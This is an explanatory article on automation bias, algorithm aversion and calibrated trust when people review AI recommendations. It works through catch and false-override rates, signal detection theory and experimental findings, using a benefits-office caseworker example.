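# Automation Bias, Algorithm Aversion and Calibrated Trust in Human Oversight of AI Decisions

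## What do automation bias, algorithm aversion and calibrated trust mean?

Automation bias and algorithm aversion are opposite errors that people make when they review a computer's output. A person shows automation bias by following a machine's wrong advice, or by missing a problem the machine failed to flag, when available evidence would have shown the error. A person shows algorithm aversion by rejecting a machine's advice even though following it would give better results. Calibrated trust is trust that matches how reliable the system is, both overall and in the case at hand. Researchers study it because people with calibrated trust should be less prone to either error. Early studies of automation bias were mostly about aircraft cockpits, but the same errors now matter in any office or hospital where an AI system proposes a decision and a person has to confirm it.

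### Four outcomes of one review

For example, a caseworker in a benefits office might review an application for housing support that an AI system recommends refusing. The caseworker can accept the recommendation or override it by reversing or replacing it. The recommendation is either right or wrong, so the review has four possible outcomes.

| | Caseworker accepts | Caseworker overrides |
|---|---|---|
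| **Recommendation is right** | Right advice accepted: a correct decision | Right advice rejected: a false override, and possibly algorithm aversion |
| **Recommendation is wrong** | Wrong advice accepted: a missed error, and possibly automation bias | Wrong advice rejected: a catch |

Two rates describe how a group of reviewers does across many files. The catch rate, *c*, is the share of the AI's wrong recommendations that reviewers override. The false-override rate, *f*, is the share of its correct recommendations that they override. If the system gets 100 of 1,000 applications wrong and the caseworkers override 60 of those, *c* is 60%. If they also override 45 of the 900 correct recommendations, *f* is 5%. The override rate, the share of all recommendations that they override, is then 10.5%.

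The gap between *c* and *f* reflects discrimination, which in this literature means the ability to tell the AI's right outputs from its wrong ones, not unfair treatment of groups. Caseworkers who overrode the AI on a random 30% of files would catch about 30% of its errors and reverse about 30% of its correct recommendations, so they would show no discrimination.

The table includes the word "possibly" because neither kind of error proves a bias. Suppose the system recommends payment based on a forged lease, and the caseworker has no way to detect the forgery. If she accepts the recommendation, she is wrong but shows no automation bias, because the definition requires evidence that she could have used. A false override doesn't prove algorithm aversion either. A caseworker who judges a certain kind of file better than the system does has good reason to override it on those files, even though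 she will sometimes be wrong.

Scholars also disagree about what counts as algorithm aversion. According to *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity*, some apply the term only where the algorithm is recognisably the best option, while others apply it to any basic disapproval of an algorithm that may be superior. The stricter definition is more useful for judging reviewers, since disapproval does no harm until it makes a decision worse, but applying it requires a known right answer. *When AI advice agrees or disagrees with human judgment*, which examined trust in AI advice in physical education, does not equate a fall in trust with algorithm aversion because its scenarios had no established correct answer, so a fall in trust might have been sensible.

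### Commission, omission and complacency

Automation bias takes two forms. In an error of commission, a person acts on a wrong output, as when the caseworker refuses an eligible family because the system recommended it. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the system gave no warning. For example, a system that flags files for suspected fraud might miss one in which the bank statements contradict the application, and the caseworker pays the claim without noticing the contradiction. The four-outcome table also covers errors of omission if the system's silence counts as a recommendation to proceed.

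*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that much later work builds on, describes a maritime case of omission. When the navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew failed to intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground.

Complacency is closely related to automation bias, and authors often treat the two together. It means checking an automated system less than its error rate and the stakes warrant. A caseworker who approves a week's files without reading them is complacent even if the system got them all right.

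### Misuse and disuse

The older terms, misuse and disuse, come from Parasuraman and Riley's 1997 review of research on how people use automation. Misuse is overreliance on automation, which can lead people to monitor it poorly or make biased decisions. Disuse is the neglect or underuse of automation. Lee and See give the example of paper mills, where some operators rejected automated controllers and so lost part of the benefit.

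Parasuraman and Riley attributed much of the disuse of automation to false alarms, and the false alarms to designers who ignore how rare the hazard is. Suppose one application in 1,000 is fraudulent, and a detector flags 99% of fraudulent applications and 1% of honest ones. In 1,000 applications, it will almost certainly flag the one fraud, along with about ten honest applications. Roughly ten in eleven alarms are therefore false, even though the detector is "99% accurate", and staff who learn to ignore it are responding to the false alarms they see.

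They also named automation abuse, which occurs when designers automate a function, or managers introduce the automation, without due regard for how it will affect human performance. The operator is then left with whatever tasks the machine doesn't do. Abuse can promote both misuse and disuse, which is a reason to be careful about blaming the caseworker for either.

Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, apply the same two concepts to large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, under the names overreliance and underreliance. They stress that overreliance is a behavior rather than a feeling about the system, and that people usually overrely without meaning to hand over responsibility.

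### Trust is an attitude, reliance is an act

Lee and See define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. The agent can be a person or a machine. Reliance is acting on the system's advice, whatever one thinks of it. Lee and See connect trust to reliance through a sequence from social psychology, in which beliefs about a system shape an attitude towards it, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention becomes behaviour only as far as circumstances allow.

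Circumstances often prevent people's reliance on a system from matching their trust in it. A caseworker may think poorly of a system because she has seen it misread three tenancy agreements this month, but she will accept its recommendations anyway if she has forty files to close by five o'clock or a manager who has told staff to follow it. She may also trust the system but not rely on it, because the office requires her own assessment or because consulting the system takes longer than reading a two-page file. Lee and See mention operators who have no time to engage the automation and operators for whom the effort outweighs the benefit.

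In *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse*, Beck, Dzindolet and Pierce (2002) describe "action errors", in which a person knows whether the human or the machine would do better and still picks the worse option. Correcting the person's opinion of the system would not prevent these errors, because that opinion is already right.

Researchers define trust differently. A popular definition in management research is a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, which is closer to an intention than an attitude. Lee and See object that this definition mixes the effect of trust with the effects of workload and of operators' confidence in their own skill. Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023), in *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, note another usage, in which people merely rely on objects and trust only what could betray them.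 Defining trust as an attitude suits the study of reviewers best because it leaves open whether the attitude changes any decision.

Measurements support distinguishing how much people say they trust or rely on an AI system from how they act on its recommendations. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.425 between how much participants said they relied on an AI system and their tendency to follow its recommendations, so their ratings account for about 18% of the variation in following. *Transparent systems, opaque results* also found only a modest correlation between trust and compliance, which it presents as replicating the general finding. An organisation that surveys its reviewers about their trust in a system therefore learns rather little about what they do with its output.

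### What makes trust appropriate

Lee and See judge trust by how well it matches the system's actual capabilities, and distinguish three aspects of that match: calibration, resolution and specificity.

Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Overtrust is trust that exceeds the system's capability, and it can lead to misuse. Distrust is trust that falls short of that capability, which can lead to disuse. Suppose that half the office's files are renewals, where the system is right 98% of the time, and half are new applications, where it is right 62% of the time. It is then right 80% of the time overall. A caseworker who expects 80% accuracy on every file is perfectly calibrated on average, but she overtrusts the system on new applications and distrusts it on renewals.

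Resolution is how much trust changes when capability changes. If the caseworker expects 82% on renewals and 78% on new applications, she has noticed the difference but badly underestimates it, so her resolution is poor.

Specificity is how much she varies her trust between parts of the system, and over time and across situations. With high functional specificity, she judges each part separately, and may trust the system's income arithmetic but not its reading of handwritten letters. With high temporal specificity, she adjusts her trust as circumstances change, for instance by expecting more errors in the week after a new benefit rule takes effect.

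People build such expectations from information about performance (the system's record), process (how it works) and purpose (what its designers meant it for). A caseworker who knows only the record has no warning when the office starts using the system on a kind of claim it wasn't designed for. Lee and See observe that trust based on only one of these tends to be volatile, and that making information available does not by itself ensure appropriate trust.

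Reviewers with calibrated trust in the system as a whole must also identify which individual recommendations are wrong, which is the hardest part of the job. A reviewer who correctly expects 95 of 100 recommendations to be right still needs something in the files that points to the other five. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) cites a definition of appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and to act on the difference.

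### Do the two failures lie on one scale?

Many authors treat automation bias and algorithm aversion as opposites. *Rapid Trust Calibration through Interpretable and Uncertainty-Aware AI* describes them as pushing trust away from calibration in opposite directions. Zerilli, Bhatt and Weller (2022), in *How transparency modulates trust in artificial intelligence*, offer a similar scale that runs from opposition, where people resist the system's advice, through vigilance to loafing. Loafing is named after social loafing, the tendency of people to make less effort in a group. Inuwa-Dutse, Toniolo and colleagues, in *Algorithmic loafing and mitigation strategies in Human-AI teams*, describe its algorithmic form as mindless adherence to machine recommendations by people reluctant to engage with them analytically. The scale suggests that reviewers perform best when vigilant, but whether they do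 depends on conditions. The calibrated-trust band, the range of readiness to override within which reviewer and AI together outperform either alone, can be empty.

Reviewers differ in their readiness to override and in discrimination, which is how well they tell wrong recommendations from correct ones. A single scale from loafing to opposition would be accurate only if they differed in readiness alone. A readier reviewer catches more errors but also reverses more correct recommendations, so *c* and *f* rise together and one failure shrinks as the other grows. The caseworkers above have *c* at 60% and *f* at 5%. A colleague with *c* at 20% and *f* at 15% accepts more wrong recommendations than they do and also rejects more correct ones, so no position on that scale describes her. She might accept recommendations unchecked on files that bore her and override them on files about which she has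 strong opinions.

Some findings also fit the scale badly. Lee and See describe a 1993 experiment that used a questionnaire to measure complacency, meaning a general tendency to trust automation. When the system's reliability stayed constant, people who scored high detected 53.4% of automation failures, while low scorers detected 18.7%. Lee and See call the result unexpected and suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust, an explanation they leave for further research. *Beyond Risk Reduction*, a study of attitudes to AI in China, found that trust can go together with heightened attention to risk, though attitudes are only indirect evidence of whether people catch errors. Testing whether the two failures lie on one scale requires measuring each separately.

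### How experiments measure reliance

The usual method is called the judge-advisor system, with the human as judge and the AI as advisor. The participant answers a question alone, sees the AI's advice, and then answers again. Any change between the two answers shows the effect of the advice.

When the only possible answers are "grant" and "refuse", only cases where the advice contradicts the participant's first answer are informative. If her first answer was right and the advice is wrong, switching is overreliance and keeping her answer is correct. If her first answer was wrong and the advice is right, switching is correct and keeping her answer is underreliance.

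When a caseworker's first answer already matches a system's advice, her final answer will almost always match it too, and an observer cannot tell whether she weighed the advice, followed it blindly or never read it. Suppose she and the system are each right on 80 of 100 yes-or-no files, and their errors are independent. Both will be right on 64 files and both wrong on 4, so they will agree on 68 even if she never reads the advice. A manager who saw only her final decisions might conclude that she follows the system about two thirds of the time. He might also count the 4 shared errors as automation bias, though she made them on her own.

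Numerical estimates show the same thing in the arithmetic. Researchers often compute the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

A participant who first estimates 100, sees advice of 140 and settles on 120 has a weight of one half. If the advice had also been 100, the denominator would be zero and the weight would be undefined. Agreement may still affect the participant in ways that the change in her answer cannot show. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites evidence that people examine an AI's reasoning less closely when they agree with its conclusion.

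Raees and Papangelis found 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance with objective metrics. Twenty used a step-by-step protocol of this kind, and four showed the advice from the outset (some did both). The step-by-step design is less realistic, because a caseworker who finds a recommendation at the top of the file never forms the independent first answer that the experiment requires. Twenty of the 22 studies recruited novices. Field evidence was even scarcer in the related literature on calibrating trust, where Wischnewski and colleagues found no field studies in their review of 96 papers published up to early 2023.

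The best current experiments report results separately for right and wrong advice, which can change the conclusion. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations in plain language raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But when the advice was wrong, participants corrected it in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The effect of explanations on how often people followed the advice also did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice. Participants who accept more advice of both kinds will score higher on appropriate reliance whenever most of the advice is right, and the paper warns against reading the gain as an improved ability to tell right advice from wrong.

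## Why can performance peak between accepting everything and ignoring the machine?

A reviewer who overrides an AI system only where her evidence against it is strongest can improve on it, because most of those overrides will be right. If she also overrides on weaker grounds, a growing share of her overrides will replace correct recommendations with wrong ones, and eventually these errors undo the gain. Performance then peaks between accepting everything and deciding every case alone. The peak exists only if she can tell the system's wrong recommendations from its right ones well enough. How well depends on the system's accuracy and on how much harm each kind of mistake does.

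### Counting the right decisions

Suppose a caseworker reviews yes/no recommendations from a system that is right on a share *a* of them. Her final decision is right if she accepts a correct recommendation or overrides a wrong one. She accepts correct recommendations at a rate of 1 − *f* and overrides wrong ones at the catch rate *c*, so:

team accuracy = *a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)*c*

Her overrides consist of false overrides and catches:

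override rate = *af* + (1 − *a*)*c*

If she accepts everything, *c* and *f* are both zero and team accuracy is simply *a*. Her review therefore adds (1 − *a*)*c* and takes away *af*. It helps only if the first quantity is larger, which means that:

*c*/*f* > *a*/(1 − *a*)

The right-hand side is the odds that a recommendation is correct. If the system is right 90% of the time, the odds are 9 to 1, so she must be more than nine times as likely to override a wrong recommendation as a correct one. In *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) express the same condition in counts, requiring that correct overrides outnumber wrong ones.

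The formulas assume that there are only two possible answers, so reversing a wrong one always gives the right one. A caseworker choosing among three benefit rates could replace one wrong rate with another. In that case, *c* should include only the overrides that reach the right answer.

### A worked example

In this example, a system is right on 900 of 1,000 applications. The caseworker could override it only on strong suspicion, or on weaker suspicion as well. She could also ignore it and use only her own judgement, in which case an "override" is any file where her answer differs from the system's. The figures below are invented.

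| How she reviews | *c* | *f* | Catches | False overrides | Right decisions | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 900 | 0% |
| Overrides on strong suspicion | 0.40 | 0.01 | 40 | 9 | 931 | 4.9% |
| Overrides on weaker suspicion too | 0.60 | 0.04 | 60 | 36 | 924 | 9.6% |
| Uses only her own judgement | 0.80 | 0.15 | 80 | 135 | 845 | 21.5% |

Accuracy peaks among these settings at 931 right decisions, with an override rate of 4.9%. It falls at higher rates because most of the additional overrides are wrong. On strong suspicion she makes 49 overrides, and 40 of them are right. Acting on weaker suspicion adds 47 more, of which only 20 are right. Using her own judgement throughout adds another 119, of which again only 20 are right. An extra override is worth making only when the system is more likely wrong than right on that file, and this is no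 longer true of the files she adds on weaker suspicion.

In this example, the system alone gets 900 decisions right and the caseworker alone gets 845, so the calibrated-trust band covers every setting with more than 900 right decisions. The band begins just above an override rate of zero and ends between 9.6%, where she gets 924 right, and 21.5%, where she gets 845. A straight line between those two points crosses 900 at about 13%, but the table gives only four settings, so the exact peak and the exact end of the band could lie elsewhere.

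She can therefore override the system nearly three times as often as is best for accuracy and still get slightly more files right than the system would alone. But she gets fewer right if she works without the system than if she approves all its recommendations unread.

### One reviewer, several thresholds

Signal detection theory, which describes how people distinguish a signal from noise under uncertainty, treats the caseworker's options as different thresholds. Each file arouses some degree of suspicion, and she overrides the recommendation when her suspicion passes the threshold. Wrong recommendations arouse more suspicion on average, but some correct ones arouse more than some wrong ones. A lower threshold therefore raises both *c* and *f*.

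The theory separates the threshold from sensitivity, written *d*′, which is the distance in standard deviations between the average suspicion aroused by wrong recommendations and by correct ones. If both distributions are bell-shaped with equal spread, as is usually assumed, *d*′ is 2.1, 2.0 and 1.9 in the three rows in which she overrides. She therefore has practically the same ability in all three, but uses it at different thresholds. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply this approach to detecting inaccurate and unfair outputs.

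Accuracy alone doesn't reveal the threshold. The caseworker gets 924 files right at an override rate of 9.6%, but linear interpolation between the first two rows gives the same result at about 3.8%. She overrides too readily at the higher rate and too rarely at the lower one, so advice that helped her in one case would hurt her in the other. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) reports such a difference between designs of AI support. Overall accuracy was similar, but designs that gave people a recommendation led them to require less evidence before deciding.

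Schoeffer and colleagues give a starker hypothetical case. People who can't tell right recommendations from wrong ones follow a 70%-accurate system half the time and reach 50% accuracy. Two kinds of explanation each raise that to 60%. With one kind, people follow the system only 30% of the time, but every recommendation they follow is correct. With the other, they follow it 90% of the time, and every override is a mistake. The two explanations would score the same in an evaluation based only on accuracy.

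Accepting more advice can also raise accuracy by itself. In the used-car experiment from *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, the AI's price advice combined an assessment of photographs with an assessment of specifications. The advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the two assessments agreed, but participants followed it more when they could see that the assessments agreed. If people override a 75%-accurate yes/no system at random, each increase of ten percentage points in acceptance raises accuracy by five points.

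### When there is no peak

For a reviewer with no discrimination, *c* and *f* are equal. If both are *x*, the formula becomes:

team accuracy = *a* − (2*a* − 1)*x*

This is a straight line, so the best result lies at one end. For any system that is right more than half the time, that end is accepting everything. With the 90%-accurate system, a caseworker who reversed 49 files at random would get about 861 right, against 931 for the caseworker who made 49 overrides on strong suspicion. Picking files at random and deciding those on her own judgement would not help either, because her result would then fall between 845 and 900, below the 900 she would get by accepting everything.

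Luck can create the appearance of a peak, especially in small samples. Schoeffer and colleagues consider a system that is right on 7 of 10 cases and a person who follows its advice on 7 of the 10, chosen at random. The person has an 18.3% chance of being right more often than the system. With 100 cases, 60% AI accuracy and a following rate of 95%, the chance is about 31%. A small team advantage in an experiment is therefore weak evidence that people could detect the system's errors.

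Even a reviewer with good discrimination may have nothing to add to a very accurate system. Suppose the same caseworker works with a system that is right on 990 of 1,000 files. If she overrides it only on strong suspicion, she catches 4 of its 10 errors and reverses about 10 of its correct recommendations, which leaves 984 files right. If she also overrides on weaker suspicion, 956 are right. Her ratio of *c* to *f* is at most 40, well below the system's 99-to-1 odds of being right. These figures probably overstate her performance, because they assume she stays as alert as before, whereas reviewers tend to catch a smaller share of errors as errors become rarer.

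She could in principle raise her threshold further and override only the most blatant errors. With bell-shaped distributions and a *d*′ of 2, the best threshold would catch about one error in ten and reverse one correct recommendation in 2,000. She would then make about one more correct decision per 2,000 files than if she accepted everything. Under these assumptions, the band in which overriding helps exists but is too narrow for an office to aim at.

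A less accurate system is easier to improve on. Schoeffer and colleagues applied their analysis to an earlier experiment on explanations and fairness, in which the system was right 57% of the time. Their figures imply that participants without explanations overrode about 50% of its wrong recommendations and 33% of its correct ones. They were mediocre at telling the two apart, but the ratio of these rates, 1.5, exceeded the 1.33 needed to improve on the system, and accuracy rose to 59.5%. In another experiment they re-examined, the system was right about 67% of the time, and participants who saw static explanations overrode roughly 13% of its wrong recommendations and 15% of its correct ones. These participants were about six points less accurate than the system, so they would have done better to accept everything.

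*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) studies a larger collection of ten datasets, with more than 41,000 decisions on tasks such as diagnosing skin lesions and detecting deepfakes. Participants were also poor at telling correct advice from incorrect advice. When the AI contradicted a participant's own answer, the participant rejected its advice in 80% of cases where the AI was wrong, but also in 66% of cases where it was right.

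The condition for useful review also applies to these disagreements. Disagreements where the AI was right made up 21% of all cases, and those where it was wrong made up 13%, so *c*/*f* had to exceed about 1.6. It was 1.2. In these disagreements, always accepting the AI's advice would have given participants the right answer in 21% of all cases, but their actual choices did so in only about 17.5%. These figures are pooled, and in some of the datasets people with AI advice did outperform the AI. Berger and colleagues attribute the shortfall both to participants' weak ability to tell correct advice from wrong advice and to too little use of the advice overall. The invented caseworker is a far better judge than the average participant. If all her strong suspicions concern files where she would disagree with the system, she rejects half of the wrong recommendations she disagrees with and only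 7% of the correct ones.

### When one mistake costs more than another

So far every mistake has counted the same. If a missed error costs *k* times as much as a false override, each catch is worth *k* times as much, and review pays when:

*c*/*f* > *a*/(*k*(1 − *a*))

If a missed error is five times as bad as a false override (*k* = 5), the required ratio for the 99%-accurate system falls from 99 to about 20, and overriding on strong suspicion is worthwhile again. Accepting everything leaves 10 missed errors, for a weighted total of 50. Overriding on strong suspicion leaves 6 missed errors and about 10 false overrides, for a total of about 40. Review becomes worthwhile once a missed error is about two and a half times as bad as a false override. Overriding on weaker suspicion would raise the total to about 60, so she should still override only on strong suspicion.

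Unequal costs also move the peak. With the 90%-accurate system and *k* at 5, the total cost is 500 if she accepts everything, 309 if she overrides on strong suspicion, 236 if she also overrides on weaker suspicion and 235 if she uses only her own judgement. She should override far more often than the 4.9% that was best for accuracy, and she gains almost nothing by consulting the system at the settings in the table. If a false override were instead five times as bad as a missed error, accepting everything would cost 100 and overriding on strong suspicion 105. The band would then contain none of the settings in the table.

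Schoeffer and colleagues use F-scores, a family of accuracy measures from machine learning that can treat following wrong advice as worse than overriding right advice. In an office, it is easier to discuss directly how bad each error is, for example whether a wrongful refusal is five times as bad as a wrongful payment.

However, a single value of *k* is often misleading, because the harm depends on the final decision. A wrongly refused family is equally badly off whether the caseworker accepted a mistaken recommendation to refuse or reversed a correct recommendation to pay. One ratio works well if reviewers see only recommended refusals, because every missed error is then a wrongful refusal and every false override a wrongful payment. If they see both kinds of recommendation, the office should estimate *c* and *f* separately for each and weight the resulting errors by the harm they do. It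 should also count the reviewers' time, which the formulas leave out. In the worked example, the office pays for 1,000 reviews to get 31 more decisions right.

### How far the following rate limits accuracy

The following rate *r* is the share of recommendations that a reviewer accepts, so it equals one minus the override rate. It doesn't determine her accuracy, but it sets limits on it:

|*a* + *r* − 1| ≤ team accuracy ≤ 1 − |*a* − *r*|

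She reaches the upper limit if she always chooses the best files to override. If she overrides fewer recommendations than the system gets wrong, every override corrects an error, but some errors remain. If she overrides more than it gets wrong, she corrects every error, but the extra overrides are all mistakes. Either way, the smallest share of decisions she can get wrong is the gap between *a* and *r*. She reaches the lower limit if she reverses correct recommendations first, and wrong ones only when no correct ones are left.

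The analysis goes back to *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues, 2022), which studied lending decisions with a system that was right on two thirds of the applications shown. If people follow such a system two thirds of the time, their accuracy can be anywhere from 33.3% to 100%. If they follow it 90% of the time, the same calculation gives a range of 56.7% to 76.7%. If they always follow it, their accuracy equals the system's, 66.7%. Schoeffer and colleagues later worked out the limits for every rate at which people might follow the system.

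The upper limit means that a reviewer can beat the system only if *r* exceeds 2*a* − 1, so her override rate must be less than twice the system's error rate. With a 90%-accurate system, someone who overrides 20% or more of its recommendations cannot outperform it, however well she chooses. The caseworker who uses only her own judgement differs from the system on 21.5% of files, so even if she chose that many overrides perfectly, she would get 885 right. With a 99%-accurate system, the limit is 2%. These limits apply when all mistakes are equally harmful, and they loosen when missed errors do much more harm.

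Following the system too much and following it too little therefore affect performance differently. A reviewer who accepts nearly everything can still slightly outperform the system if her few overrides are good, but one who overrides beyond the limit can't.

### Separating two kinds of loss

A reviewer can fall short of the best possible result by following the AI too often or too rarely, or by following it in the wrong cases. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) separates errors in how often people follow the AI from errors in when they follow it by comparing their decisions with those of an ideal decision-maker. It considers only cases where the person's own answer differs from the AI's.

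Guo and colleagues use four scores. The baseline is the better of the two results that the person and the AI would achieve alone. The benchmark is the result of an ideal decision-maker who sees both answers and the case, and always picks the answer with the better expected result. The restricted benchmark falls between these two and is the best result the ideal decision-maker could achieve if they had to follow the AI exactly as often as the real person did. The last score is the person's actual result. Reliance loss is the benchmark minus the restricted benchmark, and discrimination loss is the restricted benchmark minus the actual result. Both are divided by the difference between the benchmark and the baseline, so that each loss is a share of what the person and the AI could have gained by working together.

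In the caseworker's example, her own answer differs from that of the 90%-accurate system on 215 files. The system is right on 135 of those and she is right on 80. Both give the same wrong answer on another 20. If the files contained enough evidence to settle every disagreement, an ideal decision-maker would get 980 right, 80 more than the system alone.

| | Strong suspicion | Weaker suspicion too |
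|---|---|---|
| Overrides | 49 | 96 |
| Benchmark | 980 | 980 |
| Best result with the same number of overrides | 949 | 964 |
| Actual result | 931 | 924 |
| Reliance loss | 31 (39% of the possible gain) | 16 (20%) |
| Discrimination loss | 18 (23%) | 40 (50%) |

Going from 49 to 96 overrides brings the caseworker closer to the ideal decision-maker's 80. Her reliance loss halves, but her discrimination loss more than doubles, and she gets seven more files wrong. Urging her to override more often would improve her following rate but make her decisions worse.

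The split between discrimination loss and reliance loss depends on how much the evidence could have shown. If her own suspicion already captured everything the files can reveal, nobody could do better than she does at each threshold. There would be no discrimination loss, and the seven files she loses by acting on weaker suspicion would all be reliance loss. Guo and colleagues faced the same difficulty with real data. In their main calculations, they treated each recorded outcome as something an ideal decision-maker could have known from the case, which sets the benchmark too high. They repeated the analysis with a more cautious benchmark, which grouped similar cases, and report that it confirmed their conclusions.

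Guo and colleagues applied the method to three published experiments. In one, by Bansal and colleagues, participants answered multiple-choice questions from a law school admission test with an AI that was about as accurate as they were. Together, they and the AI did better than either alone. Participants followed the AI more often than was ideal, and Bansal and colleagues had offered this as the reason explanations didn't help. But Guo and colleagues found that this excess lowered performance very little, and that participants had achieved only a small part of the possible gain. Most of the loss came from following the AI on the wrong questions, so explanations that only adjusted people's overall trust would have left most of it in place.

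In a second experiment, by Lai and Tan, people tried to spot deceptive hotel reviews. The AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker who combined their answers with the AI's could hardly have done better than accepting every AI answer. Participants who were told how accurate the AI was had a smaller discrimination loss than those shown heatmaps highlighting the words behind its prediction, but about the same reliance loss.

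In the remaining experiment, by Fogliato and colleagues, participants predicted whether defendants would be rearrested. Those who made their own prediction before seeing the AI's had a lower reliance loss but a slightly higher discrimination loss than those who saw the AI's prediction from the start.

Guo and colleagues acknowledge that a measure aimed at one loss will probably affect the other. They also point out that discrimination loss can arise when a person misjudges either the AI's chance of being right on a case or her own. These two causes would need different remedies.

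### Why a matching average is not enough

A caseworker who knows that the system is right 90% of the time might reasonably decide to follow it 90% of the time. Her average trust and her reliance would both match its record. Under the limits above, she could then get anywhere from 800 to 1,000 files right. If she chose which files to override at random, she would expect to get 820 right, 80 fewer than if she had accepted everything. This is one reason Raees and Papangelis conclude that measures of trust don't show whether people rely on AI appropriately.

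An average can also hide differences between kinds of case. The benefits office described earlier handles equal numbers of renewals, where the system is 98% accurate, and new applications, where it is 62% accurate. On renewals, a caseworker's overrides help only if her *c*/*f* exceeds 49. On new applications, it need only exceed about 1.6. If her *c* and *f* are the same as before on both kinds of file, the best single setting of the four is to override on weaker suspicion, which gives 888 right decisions in 1,000. If she instead accepts all the renewals and uses her own judgement on all the new applications, she gets about 905 right. But a caseworker who expects 80% accuracy on every file has no reason to treat the two kinds differently.

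## Why do people accept wrong advice from a machine?

Real reviewers, unlike the caseworker in the worked examples, do not read every file with the same care. Experiments suggest that people often follow wrong advice because they never look at the evidence against it. They may be busy with something else, looking may take effort, or they may have learned that there is usually nothing to find. Some people see the evidence and follow the advice anyway, but how often this happens is less clear.

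### Attention moves to other tasks

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people operate a flight simulator in four 30-minute sessions. Participants steered by hand and managed the fuel while an automated routine checked for system malfunctions. They also had to catch the malfunctions that the routine missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant for some participants, either low or high, and alternated between low and high every ten minutes for the others.

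After about 20 minutes, people whose automated routine had constant reliability were substantially worse at catching its failures than people whose routine varied in reliability. When monitoring was the only task, participants caught the failures very efficiently whether or not reliability changed, so the failures were easy enough to see. People seem to have missed them because steering and managing fuel took up their attention, and a routine that performed consistently gave them little reason to check it. The result doesn't show that *high* reliability makes people complacent, since the constant group included people whose routine had consistently low reliability.

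People might also miss such events without any automation. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested this in an experiment published in 1999. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes the experiment, and Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, gives fuller results for what is evidently the same one. Eighty students used a joystick to follow a moving target while they watched a set of gauges and a map. They faced 100 events over eight simulated flights. Half the students had an automated aid that announced events and told them how to respond, but it failed to announce six of the events and gave wrong instructions for another six. The experimenters told these students that the aid was imperfect and that the gauges and map were always right.

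| Events | Correct responses with the aid | Correct responses without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 on which the aid was right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 on which the aid was silent | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 on which the aid was wrong | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

(The 6.0 comes from subtracting the other figures in its column from the total.)

Students with the aid missed 41% of the six events on which it was silent (errors of omission), compared with 3% for students without it. Students with the aid also followed its wrong instructions 65% of the time (errors of commission). Nearly a quarter of them followed all six wrong instructions, and only one student followed none.

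The aid still improved performance overall, by a net five correct responses. Students got about eleven more events right where the aid was right and about six fewer where it gave no prompt or a wrong one. But a student who did whatever the aid indicated would have got 88 events right. The students got 88.7 right, even though they also had gauges that never failed, so their own monitoring added almost nothing.

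They trusted the aid too little. On average, they thought it announced 81% of events and gave correct instructions 82% of the time, when the true figure for both was 94%. They still relied on it when it was wrong, and telling them its true reliability would presumably have made them check it less.

### Checking and correcting take effort

Students who followed a wrong instruction might not have looked at the gauges, or they might have looked and believed the aid instead. Skitka tried to separate the two explanations by giving 70 other students a written scenario in which an aircraft's computer reports a fire in engine 1, but the gauges show that engine 1 is normal and engine 2 is failing. Each student made 18 choices about which engine to shut down, as the stated reliability of the computer and of the gauges varied.

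On a scale from −1 (always follow the gauges) to +1 (always follow the computer), the average was 0.01. When one source was more reliable, most students followed it, and when both were equally reliable, they showed no significant preference. Some students leaned towards the computer and others the gauges, but these tendencies cancelled out. Skitka concluded that the students in the simulator had failed to check the gauges, rather than checked and disregarded them.

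The scenario removed everything that makes checking hard. Students had both readings in front of them, knew how reliable each was, and had no target to follow with a joystick. The result shows that people have no general preference for a computer's reading over a gauge's when comparing the two takes no effort, but it can't show how a busy person responds to a contradiction she half notices.

Effort also matters after a reviewer has found an error, because correcting it takes work. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) studied this with 2,784 online participants. Each participant saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a figure, such as the company's direct emissions for 2020, and participants judged whether it was correct. The figures were presented as an AI's suggestions, but the researchers had written them to control the errors.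 Half the participants only had to mark a wrong figure as wrong, while the others also had to enter the right one. The researchers scored the last seven tables, four of which came with a wrong figure.

Participants who had to enter the right figure accepted more of the wrong suggestions and rejected fewer of the correct ones, so both the catch rate *c* and the false-override rate *f* fell. Their accuracy was no lower, at 68% against 66% for participants without the extra work, and a regression that controlled for personal characteristics showed no difference. Because there were four wrong suggestions for every three correct ones, the drop in *f*, in percentage points, must have been at least a third larger than the drop in *c* to keep accuracy from falling.

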